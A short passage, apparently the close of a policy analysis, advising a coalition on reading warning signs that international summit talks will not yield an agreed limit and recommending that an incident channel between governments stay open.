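One or two of these signs would be normal in the first months. If most of them persist after two more summits, the coalition should assume that the talks will not produce a limit. It should still keep the incident channel open, because governments need a way to explain an accident to each other even if they agree on nothing else.
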